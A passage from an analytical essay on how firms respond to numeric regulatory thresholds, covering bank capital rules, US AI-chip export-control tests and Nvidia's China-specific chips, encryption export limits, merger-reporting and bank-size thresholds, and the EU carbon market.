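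Estimates are firmer for mortgages because the data are better. The share of new American home loans made by non-banks nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (2018), Greg Buchak and colleagues attributed about 60% of that growth to regulation, including lawsuits and closer supervision as well as capital rules, and about 30% to better technology. There is no generally accepted breakdown of this kind for private credit. Capital rules have probably sped up private credit's growth, but they are unlikely to account for most of it, given the older trend and the demand from investors.

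Private credit also differs from the conduits in who bears the losses. A fund typically borrows around a dollar for each dollar its investors put in, so its loans would have to lose about half their value before its lenders lost anything. The risk is harder for supervisors to see, but much more of it has left the banks.

### The American rules in 2026

The Basel Committee finished the last part of Basel III in 2017, and the United States has not yet put it into force. In 2023 American regulators proposed a version that would have raised capital requirements by 16% for the banks it covered, and in 2024 the Federal Reserve offered a milder one, with a 9% rise for the largest banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) attributes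 the failure of the 2023 plan to opposition from Congress, the banks and some Federal Reserve governors.

The regulators started again in March 2026 with three proposals that would lower capital requirements. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026) forecast a modest reduction for large banks and a somewhat bigger one for smaller banks. One governor voted against the plan.

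The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) includes several changes that address the problems of notches and reporting dates. The largest banks pay a capital surcharge that rises in steps of 0.5% of risk-weighted assets, so a bank with $1 trillion of those assets that barely crosses a threshold needs another $5 billion of capital. The proposal would cut the steps to 0.1%, or $1 billion for the same bank. It would also replace year-end figures with annual averages for some of the measures that determine the surcharge, because banks have been adjusting their books at year-end.

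The 1988 weights also left out the risk from rising interest rates. Government bonds have a weight of zero because governments rarely default, but their prices fall when rates rise. The Committee knew this and left it for later work. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising rates had left it with about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, almost as much as its equity. The 2026 proposal would make most banks with $100 billion to $700 billion of assets count losses on some of their bonds in their capital, phased in over five years. It would not cover bonds that a bank says it will hold to maturity, which accounted for most of Silicon Valley Bank's losses.

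Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that the rules were nearly final. The Board is due to vote on 10 December, according to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026).

The regulators presented the package partly as a way to boost lending (ABA Banking Journal, *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements*, 2026). For all but the largest banks, it would lower the weight on company loans from 100% to 95%, so a $100 million loan would need $7.6 million of capital at the basic 8%, down from $8 million. If shareholders' money costs 5 percentage points more than borrowed money, as Acharya and colleagues assumed, the bank would save about $20,000 a year, or 0.02% of the loan. That is unlikely to bring much lending back to banks, because companies already borrow from private credit funds that commonly charge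 whole percentage points more.

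## Export-control performance limits: chips and software built to the line

Banks got round capital rules by moving loans to companies the rules did not cover. A manufacturer facing an export limit can more simply make a second version of its product that falls just under the limit. The United States has set numeric limits on exports of computers and encryption software for decades, and on AI chips since 2022. These limits are meant to keep technology from foreign buyers, so their effect depends on how those buyers adapt as well as on what American companies do.

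### Supercomputers and 40-bit keys

In the 1990s the US government rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. From 1996 an American company needed a licence to sell a computer rated above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in any of about 50 countries, including China, Russia and India. The limit for military buyers was 2,000 MTOPS.

Ordinary computers soon caught up with the limit. In 1999 Apple advertised its new desktop, the Power Mac G4, by surrounding it with tanks and boasting that the government classed it as a weapon. The government raised the civilian limit to 12,300 MTOPS that year, 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002, which was 27 times the limit six years earlier.

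The metric also rated only one computer at a time, a flaw that raising the limit could not fix. By the late 1990s, researchers were building supercomputers by connecting ordinary machines that anybody could buy. Partly for this reason, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, judged the system ineffective in December 2000. The limits delayed some sales but seem to have had little lasting effect on the industry, since a company whose machine was slightly over the limit could wait for the next increase. They are among the better evidence for the strong version of Meadows's claim.

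The limit on encryption lasted longer than the U.S. government intended. An encryption key is a secret number, and a 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In 1992 the government agreed to let companies export software with 40-bit keys fairly freely. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, then offered 128-bit keys to Americans and 40-bit keys to everyone else. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke one of the 40-bit keys in eight days by trying possible keys on about 120 computers. The government allowed longer keys in stages and dropped most of the limits in January 2000.

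By then, web servers supported weak "export" modes so that foreign browsers could connect, and many operators never switched them off. In those modes, the public keys that a browser and a server use to agree on a secret had at most 512 bits. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker who could intercept traffic between a browser and a website asked the server for its export mode, and bugs in several browsers made them accept the weak key it returned. Breaking such a key took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. The vulnerable websites included that of the National Security Agency, which had helped to set the old limits.

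Two months later, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian et al., 2015) described Logjam, a related attack that exploited a flaw in the protocol itself. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of computing on that prime, an attacker could break any connection that relied on it in about a minute. This put 7% of the million most popular websites at risk. Unlike the Finnish payroll notch, the encryption limit was still causing harm 15 years after its repeal, including to Americans, whom it had never covered.

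Foreign suppliers also filled the gap. A 1999 survey led by Lance Hoffman of George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Some would have existed anyway, but the survey could not show how many.

### The 2022 test

The government's first AI chip rule dealt with the problem of clusters that had defeated the supercomputer limits. Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a fast chip is less useful if its links to other chips are slow. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, set limits on both speeds. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a company needed a licence to send a chip to China if

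link speed ≥ 600 gigabytes per second, and

bits × TOPS ≥ 4,800

TOPS means trillions of operations per second, and "bits" is the length of the numbers the chip works on. Multiplying the two prevents a manufacturer from choosing the number format that gives the lower score. A chip that does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The link speed is the total for both directions, excluding connections to memory. For both figures, BIS used the highest value the manufacturer advertised.

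Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, had a leading chip called the A100. It scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia only had to lower one of them. It kept the processing speed and cut the links to 400 gigabytes per second, according to Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022). Nvidia named the new chip the A800 and told Reuters that it met the government's "clear test".

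Making a chip that met the limits was much easier than officials had expected. They had assumed that Chinese buyers would be limited to the V100, a chip from 2017, and that a new chip for China would take years to develop, according to Allen's *DeepSeek* (2025), congressional testimony by a former Pentagon AI official. But Nvidia builds spare parts into its chips and switches off defective ones after manufacture by blowing tiny fuses. It used the same method to slow the links on finished A100s. Nvidia later made the H800 by slowing the links of its next chip, the H100, in a similar way.

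Allen reports that officials realised by December 2022 that sales of these chips were defeating the policy, but BIS did not change the test until October 2023. Nvidia's sales in China over that year exceeded $9 billion, though not all of that was for the two chips. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quotes a warning that the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, gave in December 2023. If a company redesigned a chip around a cut line to enable Chinese AI, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day".

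### The 2023 test

BIS dropped the link speed and replaced it with a measure of how much performance a company packs into each square millimetre of silicon. The formulas, as they appear in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), are

total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

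MacTOPS counts trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, the basic operation in AI. Each step counts as two operations, so TPP is normally the same number as the old bits × TOPS score. The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. A data-centre chip now needs a licence if it meets any of these conditions:

| TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
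| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The third and fourth conditions lead to milder treatment than the first two. The density test exists because companies can join small chips together. If Nvidia cut an H100, with a TPP of 15,824, into four equal pieces, each would score 3,956, under the 4,800 threshold. A buyer could then use four in place of one. But each piece would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4 and it would need a licence. According to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily, BIS said it wanted to catch chips that fell below the old limits but were still useful for training advanced AI.

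The table below applies both tests to Nvidia's chips.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Density | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Free | Licence |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | Free | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Free | Free |

Nvidia designed the H20 for the new test. Its TPP is 1.3% below the 2,400 limit, and its density is below the 3.2 limit for chips under 2,400 TPP. Nvidia gave it the H100's full link speed and more and faster memory than the H100, because the test no longer covered link speed and did not cover memory.

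Memory speed matters most during inference, when a model is answering users, because the chip has to fetch much of the model from memory for every word it writes. *Ban the H20*, an article in the Chinese-technology newsletter ChinaTalk, found that the H20 could produce words about 20% faster than the H100 on some inference work, despite having only 15% of the H100's processing performance. Carmakers made the same kind of substitution when they turned unmeasured technical progress into horsepower.

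The density test also gives chipmakers a reason to waste silicon. A chip with the H20's performance needs more than 740 square millimetres of silicon to keep its performance density under 3.2, and the H20 has 814. An equally powerful chip with only 600 square millimetres would need a licence. Japanese carmakers had a similar reason to add weight, because heavier cars faced looser fuel-economy targets. Nvidia also cut the TPP of a gaming card, the RTX 4090, from about 5,300 to about 4,700, because gaming cards needed a licence only at 4,800 or above.

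Each of these special chips exists because of a regulatory limit, which is strong evidence that the limits changed what Nvidia sold. But Nvidia only adjusted existing designs by disabling parts of them, and it kept its main products the same for everyone else.

### DeepSeek and the slower links

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek has published the most detailed account of training a model on chips made for China. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using 2,048 H800s for 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the training run cost $5.576 million, excluding the experiments that led to it.

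The H800's slow links were a particular problem for V3 because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). V3 has 671 billion parameters, the values a model learns in training, but uses only 37 billion per token, which saves a great deal of arithmetic. However, the experts sit on different chips, so each token's data has to travel to eight experts and back.

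Each of DeepSeek's servers held eight H800 chips. In practice, each chip could exchange data at about 160 gigabytes per second with chips in the same server and 50 with chips in other servers. DeepSeek's engineers took four steps to use this bandwidth efficiently.

1. They let each token use experts in at most four servers.
2. They sent the token's data once to each of those servers over the slow network, and a chip there passed it on to the right experts over the faster internal links. The internal links were 3.2 times as fast, so they could supply about three experts in the time the network took to deliver one copy.
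3. They wrote low-level code that set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing cores to manage the traffic.
4. They arranged the schedule so that chips kept computing while data was on its way.

A later paper from the company, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), adds that each server had eight fast network cards to make up for the weaker links inside it. The H800 would not have existed without the 2022 rule, so at least part of this work is clearly innovation induced by the controls.

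DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each token, can account for nearly all the difference in training compute between V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, an American model released five months earlier. The two were trained on similar amounts of text, but Llama took 30.8 million hours on H100 chips, 11 times as many chip-hours as V3. Llama also used 11 times as many parameters for each token, 405 billion compared with V3's 37 billion. Google had developed mixture-of-experts designs years before the export controls, and any company would want to use less computing, however many chips it had. The limit on the speed of links between chips made the design harder to use, and the engineering done in response mainly recovered the lost performance.

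V3's computing needs were also roughly what a forecaster might have expected. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. At that pace, the requirement would have fallen about ninefold between the first chip rule and V3's release, even without export controls.

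The controls may have had a broader effect by making chips scarce. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on chips, not money. A company short of chips has a strong reason to economise on them, but nobody can measure this effect without an unrestricted Chinese lab for comparison. Allen also traces DeepSeek's habits to its parent's trading business, where engineers were already working to make their own data centres faster. Other Chinese labs worked under the same limits and did not match DeepSeek at the time, which suggests much of the credit belongs to the company.

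The DeepSeek case mainly shows what a company could do with chips that the first export-control test allowed, so it is poor evidence about a limit that keeps good chips out. Commentators often cite it as proof that export controls failed, and Allen sees some merit in that view.

### Nvidia's sales and Huawei's chips

TechNode's *GPU giant Nvidia offers A800 for Chinese clients* (2022) called the Chinese market essential to Nvidia. The company's annual reports show that its sales in China, including Hong Kong, more than doubled between its 2022 and 2025 financial years, although their share of its revenue halved.

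| Financial year, ending in January | Sales in China | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $7.1 billion | 26% |
| 2023 | $5.8 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $10.3 billion | 17% |
| 2025 | $17.1 billion | 13% |

The share fell because AI companies elsewhere were buying far more. Nvidia might have sold even more in China without the limits, but manufacturing capacity was short for much of this time, so some of the chips it could not send to China went to other customers.

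In early 2025, Chinese technology companies had pending orders for more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion, according to *The H20 Problem* by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls. Their willingness to pay so much for a deliberately weakened chip shows how few alternatives they had.

The main Chinese alternative is the Ascend line from Huawei, a telecoms company that began selling AI chips in 2019. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's chips, made the first Ascend chips. The United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, and Huawei turned to SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker.

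SMIC makes the Ascend chips with a 7-nanometre process, about two generations behind Nvidia's. Export controls have kept extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, out of China, so SMIC has none. Allen reported that SMIC expected to process 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres by the end of 2025, enough for millions of Ascend chips a year if it made nothing else, but it also had to supply chips for Huawei's phones and laptops. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year.

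Memory is another bottleneck. Huawei's best chips have relied on high-bandwidth memory from Samsung, and in December 2024 BIS restricted sales of such memory to China, as CSIS describes. This restriction also uses a numeric threshold, covering memory that moves more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its package.

The fullest estimate of the gap in 2026 is a December 2025 forecast by the think tank IFP, *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* IFP expected Chinese factories to produce 1 to 2% as much AI computing power as the United States that year. If China received no American chips, IFP expected the US to add 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China. The range is wide mainly because it includes estimates with and without the extra speed that Nvidia's newest chips reach on 4-bit numbers. Unrestricted sales of a stronger chip, the H200, would shrink the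 US advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. It had about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, a smaller gap than the difference in output would suggest. But Huawei did not plan to match the H200 before late 2027, more than three years after Nvidia released it, and Huawei's software is harder to use. China's main problem is having too few chips.

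### Licences in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for the H20, although the chip was still under every published limit. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. In July the US government said it would grant licences, but Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 and then, according to IFP, banned imports of it.

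In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China in return for a payment to the government (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026). The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. In January 2026 BIS (2026) wrote the decision into a rule. For chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second, officials would judge each licence application separately instead of presuming that they should refuse it.

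The H200 scores 15,824 and 4,800 on those two measures. The best chip that the rule names from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, has a TPP of about 20,900. Companies had spent three years designing chips to fit the government's limits, but this time the government set the limits to fit existing chips.

*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) called H200 deliveries to China negligible in July. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first chips went to Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in August. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

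On 17 November Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping them. It gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the Chinese government was restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for the government's approval.

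At about $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy some 80,000 chips. By comparison, Elon Musk's xAI had 200,000 H100s and H200s in one American data centre by June 2025. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $18 billion, so Nvidia may not yet have counted most of them as sales, or the 600,000 figure may be too high. If the figure is right, those chips have as much processing power as about 790,000 of Huawei's 910Cs, or four years of Huawei's output at the maximum rate Kessler gave for 2025.

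Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries, and on 19 November a new rule limited this. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop remote access from undermining the controls on shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence for chips going to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide companies based in China with more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, or about 758 H200s. DeepSeek's cluster for V3, at 32 million TPP, would be nearly three times the limit.

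The total includes chips in "linked" data centres, which share work over a network as though they were one site. An operator could still serve Chinese customers from several unconnected sites of 700 chips each, and the law firm already suggests that operators consider separating computing for Chinese customers from the rest. Small separate sites would be awkward for training one large model but adequate for inference (running a trained model to answer users), so if the threshold changes how Chinese companies use foreign computing, it will probably shift that use towards inference.

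### Held back, or a protected rival

Supporters of the controls argue that they have kept China short of computing power, while critics argue that they handed Huawei a market that Nvidia would otherwise have dominated. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* makes the critics' case that restrictions sped up Chinese investment and may cost American companies the revenue that pays for their research. Commenters gave similar warnings about the 2022 test. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) reports that a member of Congress passed on a constituent's prediction that products made in China and elsewhere would fill the gap. Another commenter expected China to make its own advanced chips, at significant cost and on a slower timeline.

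Both readings could be correct, since one is mostly about the next few years and the other about the next few decades. The evidence for the first reading is good up to 2025. Chinese companies queued to buy weakened chips, and domestic factories could not have replaced those chips. Controls on chipmaking equipment probably did more than the chip limits to keep Chinese output low, because the chip limits allowed sales of the A800, the H800 and then the H20.

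From 2026 the shortage is harder to blame on the United States. The Chinese government kept out most of the 600,000 H200s that could otherwise have gone to Chinese data centres, even though Chinese companies wanted more computing power. This also weakens the critics' argument, since Huawei's protection now comes largely from the Chinese government. Critics can reply that China closed its market because, after three years of changing American rules, it no longer wanted to rely on Nvidia. That is plausible but hard to test.

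The timing also does not settle what made Huawei a rival. China set up a national fund for chipmakers in 2014, Huawei launched its first Ascend chip in 2019, and SMIC was producing 7-nanometre chips by July 2021, all before the October 2022 test. Some of this came after the United States began restricting Huawei by name in 2019, which involved no performance threshold. Nvidia could still sell in China until April 2025, and its sales there were growing, so the numeric limits only partly protected Huawei from competition.

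American export controls on chips increase demand for Huawei's Ascend chips, while controls on chipmaking equipment and memory reduce the number Huawei can supply. Chinese subsidies and import restrictions also affect its output, and no published estimate separates these effects.

China's move towards its own chips looks like restructuring, because it changes where an industry operates and which firms supply it. The performance limits are one of several causes, and how much they contributed is unknown. Huawei's sales in China are weak evidence of their effect, since many of its customers cannot freely buy Nvidia's chips. Sales in countries where buyers can choose either company would be better evidence.

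## What happens when only the number changes

The 2023 chip rule and the 1979 sulphur rule both changed what officials measured, so neither tests the weak version of Meadows's claim, that changing only the number does little. Four other changes come closer to testing it. Congress raised the size at which companies must report a merger, and later the size at which banks face stricter supervision. European officials raised a capital ratio, and the EU tightened a carbon cap that had started out too loose.

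### Mergers the government stopped seeing

Before 1976, American companies could merge first and argue with the government afterwards. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, gives the example of El Paso Natural Gas, which bought its only potential rival in one market. The government's challenge took 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 made companies notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before completing a merger, and then wait, usually 30 days.

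The Act exempted small deals. The main limit was $15 million until February 2001, when Congress raised it to $50 million. It has risen with national income since 2005 and is now $133.9 million, according to Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026).

The 2001 amendment changed little besides the threshold. It did not alter which mergers were illegal, and the agencies could still challenge a deal of any size if they found out about it. Congress also raised the filing fee for deals of $50 million or more, but the increase never exceeded 0.16% of the deal's price.

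*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) compares American mergers from 1994 to 2011 by size and by whether the companies were in the same industry, since mergers within an industry can reduce competition. Some deals were small enough to become exempt from reporting in 2001, while others were large enough to need reporting throughout. After 2001, mergers between competitors increased relative to other mergers, but only among the newly exempt deals, as expected if the old threshold had deterred harmful mergers. The yearly averages come from Wollmann's *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (2018).

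| Average per year | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Newly exempt deals | 2,128 | 1,595 |
| Notifications of them | 1,732 | 5 |
| Investigations of them | 160 | 12 |
| Deals that always needed reporting | 1,536 | 1,271 |
| Notifications of them | 1,240 | 950 |
| Investigations of them | 286 | 250 |

Mergers between competitors and other mergers both declined because the merger boom of the late 1990s ended, so the effect of the change shows up only when the two groups are compared. Wollmann estimated that the change led to 324 extra mergers between competitors a year.

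That figure is probably too high for the deals it covers. It compares changes in the number of deals, and when a boom ends, a large group normally loses more deals than a small one. Newly exempt mergers between competitors averaged about 570 a year, and there were more than twice as many other newly exempt mergers. The proportional estimates in the appendix avoid this problem and put the increase at between a fifth and a quarter, or roughly 100 mergers a year.

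However, the data leave out deals without a published price, which make up about 60% of the total. Lawyers warn clients that announcing the terms of an exempt deal can attract the authorities' attention. In a follow-up, *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (2023), Wollmann found that deals with unpublished prices grew by nearly 50% relative to deals with published prices after 2001, and that mergers between competitors also increased relative to other mergers in this group. He worked out some of the missing prices from company accounts. If a listed company reports spending $40 million on acquisitions in a year and made only one, that was the price. Most of the prices he recovered were between about $10 million and $100 million in 2022 dollars.

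Stapp accepts that the higher threshold led to more mergers but doesn't accept that they did harm. Industry codes are often far broader than real markets, so two companies with the same code may not compete. The government blocked only about 13 mergers a year before the change and 9 a year afterwards, too few to show a difference. He also suggests that the extra mergers may have been harmless ones that the cost and uncertainty of a review had discouraged. That explanation fits the data less well, because the paperwork is much the same for all mergers, but only mergers between competitors increased.

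Wollmann's later work on kidney dialysis, summarised in *How to Get Away with Merger* (2026), found evidence of harm in one industry. Patients need treatment several times a week, so they go to a clinic nearby, and two clinics worth a few million dollars each may be the whole local market. About 4,000 clinics changed owners between 1996 and 2017, and companies had to report only about half of those changes. When a reportable purchase would have left a town with little or no competition, the FTC made the buyer sell clinics in nearly 90% of cases. It almost never did so for exempt purchases. After exempt purchases that sharply reduced local competition, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86%.

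Wollmann estimates that reporting every dialysis merger would have cost the government $10 million and produced benefits of about $2.1 billion, mostly from patients living longer. The estimate leaves out the companies' reporting costs. It also depends on a model of which mergers companies would have abandoned, so the fall in survival is firmer evidence than the dollar total.

Companies might also have priced their deals just under the new line. Wollmann did not test for this, partly because the law forbids it and partly because $50 million is a round number. His data contain 293 deals at exactly $50,000,000 and at most ten in any neighboring $100,000 band. *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* (Aggarwal and Baxamusa, 2024) reports that other researchers have since found bunching below the line when the company for sale is private, since its price is easier to adjust.

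Aggarwal and Baxamusa therefore looked only at companies with publicly traded shares, whose value anyone can check, and found no bunching. But buyers in deals just below the line cut research spending, patenting and investment more than buyers just above it. Their competitors also cut back, yet saw their share prices do better. A merger that made the buyer more efficient should have hurt its rivals' share prices, so this pattern suggests weaker competition. Small listed companies are unusual, though, and the result may not apply to the private clinics and software firms involved in many of the exempt deals.

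A merger between competitors permanently removes a firm, so these results count as restructuring. They are the clearest evidence against the weak claim, because little changed except the threshold's value.

### Banks near $50 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 applied stricter rules to American banks with at least $50 billion in assets. These banks faced higher capital requirements, had to hold assets they could sell quickly, and underwent stress tests, in which supervisors estimate a bank's losses in a hypothetical recession. The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* says that asset size is transparent and hard to manipulate, but that a single cutoff can create a sudden jump in requirements.

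Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, used the bunching of banks just below Dodd-Frank's thresholds to estimate what the rules cost. Their estimates were well below the banks' own. According to the Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026), they imply a cost of about $4 million a year for a bank with just over $50 billion in assets. Only $1 million of that, or 0.002% of the bank's assets, comes from crossing the $50 billion threshold, and the rest comes from rules that start at $10 billion. Banks still kept themselves below the thresholds, presumably because staying slightly smaller cost them even less.

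In 2018 Congress raised the threshold for stricter bank rules to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve apply those rules to banks above $100 billion if it saw a need. The Federal Reserve's 2019 rules replaced the single threshold with several, at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion, with more duties at each.

The Cleveland Fed compared banks before and after this change, using data from 2016 to 2023. Among banks with $40 billion to $60 billion in assets, about three-quarters of the quarterly observations before the change were below $50 billion. That share fell once the $50 billion threshold was gone, and banks grew past $50 billion about twice as often. A new cluster appeared just below $100 billion, and a weaker one below $250 billion. Banks still crossed the new thresholds. Five grew past $100 billion under the new rules, compared with four before.

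Pandemic savings and inflation were swelling every bank's balance sheet at the time, which could explain some of the growth past $50 billion. They cannot explain the new cluster of banks below $100 billion. The evidence suggests that the threshold affected the size of banks near it but little else about them, roughly as Meadows would have predicted.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank grew much more than most banks under the higher threshold, from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021, and failed on 10 March 2023. Under the old threshold, supervisors would have stress-tested it every year from 2020, but the new rules didn't require its first test until 2024.

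Much of the argument about the failure concerns a different rule, the liquidity coverage ratio:

assets the bank can sell quickly / expected withdrawals in a 30-day crisis ≥ 100%

In its review of the failure, the Federal Reserve estimated that the bank's ratio would have been 91% in December 2022, about $8 billion short, and 83% in February 2023, about $14 billion short. The bank did not have to meet the ratio, and critics of the 2018 law blame the law for the exemption.

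The $50 billion line mattered less here than the debate suggests. The full ratio had applied to banks with $250 billion in total assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure, and Silicon Valley Bank exceeded the foreign threshold in 2020. It escaped the full ratio because regulators had dropped that metric in the 2019 rules. Banks over $50 billion with less foreign business had faced an easier version, and *Tailoring Liquidity Rules Did Not Cause the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* (Russo, 2023) cites estimates that the bank would have met it with a ratio of 107% or 144%.

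Russo, the chief economist for the Republicans on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, argues that even the full ratio would not have saved the bank. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and the bank expected another $100 billion to leave the next day, together 81% of its deposits. Covering that would have taken a ratio of about 200%. The argument is strong, since an extra $14 billion would have covered only a tenth of the withdrawals. He also calculates that meeting the ratio would have cut the risk of running out of cash by less than one percentage point. That figure deserves less weight, because it comes from a model in which a run that large has a probability of about zero.

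The case for the stricter rules depends on whether they would have made the bank act earlier. The run began after it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds and a plan to raise capital. Annual tests and a published ratio below 100% might have forced it to sell bonds or raise capital a year or two earlier, when doing so would have caused less alarm. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* (2023) concluded that tougher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

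Supervisors issued six findings on the bank's liquidity management near the end of 2021 but did not make sure that it fixed the problems. The law firm Davis Polk objects that the Federal Reserve's review was a hurried self-assessment and prefers a later review by the Fed's inspector general. Supervisory staff do have a reason to blame rules that others changed. The higher threshold probably contributed to the failure by delaying the bank's tests and keeping it longer under the lighter supervision meant for small banks, but bad management and slow supervisors were bigger causes.

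### Reaching 9% by lending less

In 2011, during the euro debt crisis, the European Banking Authority raised the minimum core capital ratio from 5% to 9% for some banks at short notice and left it unchanged for others. *Banks Response to Higher Capital Requirements* (Gropp, Mosk and colleagues, 2019) compares how matched banks in the two groups responded.

A ratio can rise because its numerator grows or its denominator shrinks. A bank with €7 billion of core capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 7%. It can reach 9% by raising €2 billion from shareholders or by cutting its risk-weighted assets to about €78 billion. The authority wanted banks to hold more capital, but either method satisfied the rule.

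The banks chose to shrink rather than raise more equity. According to *Higher capital requirements*, a summary from IWH, the German institute where Gropp works, their capital ratios rose by 1.9 percentage points more than those of matched banks, and their lending fell by 16 percentage points relative to those banks. Companies that depended on them had investment growth 6 points lower and sales growth 5 points lower than similar companies.

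Gropp and colleagues attribute this to debt overhang. New capital makes a weak bank's existing debts safer, so some of its value goes to lenders instead of to the shareholders who paid for it. If €2 billion of new capital makes the bank's bonds worth €500 million more, shareholders gain only €1.5 billion for the €2 billion they put in. They avoid that loss if the bank cuts loans instead.

In a later paper, *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, Gropp and colleagues report that the banks also responded in a third way, by increasing their official capital without a matching rise in the equity on their books. National authorities had some discretion over what counted as capital, so a bank could increase the numerator of its capital ratio without raising new money.

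Matching cannot remove every difference between the groups, and the bigger banks were already under pressure to shrink when the authority acted. The short notice also mattered, because a bank given five years can build capital out of its profits, while one that must comply within months has to sell shares in a falling market or cut loans. The results are therefore better evidence of what a sudden increase does than of what higher capital requirements do in general.

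Changing the number had a large effect here, but mostly on borrowers, and the study does not show that the banks stayed smaller. Gropp recommends that supervisors tell banks how much equity to hold, in euros, instead of setting a ratio. That would change the metric and remove the incentive to shrink.

### A cap above what companies emitted

The EU carbon market began in 2005 with a limit that required little. Governments handed out permits for 2005 to 2007 without reliable data on their factories' emissions. The permit price stayed above €20 a ton for well over a year and at one point passed €30. In April 2006 the first official count showed that companies had emitted less in 2005 than their permits allowed, and the price fell by about half. By mid-2007 it was close to zero. *Over-allocation or abatement?* (Ellerman and Buchner, 2008) estimates that emissions in the first two years were about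 3% below the number of permits.

A surplus that small could wipe out the price because companies could not keep permits for the next period, which began in 2008. A permit was useful only if the market as a whole ran short, so its price was roughly

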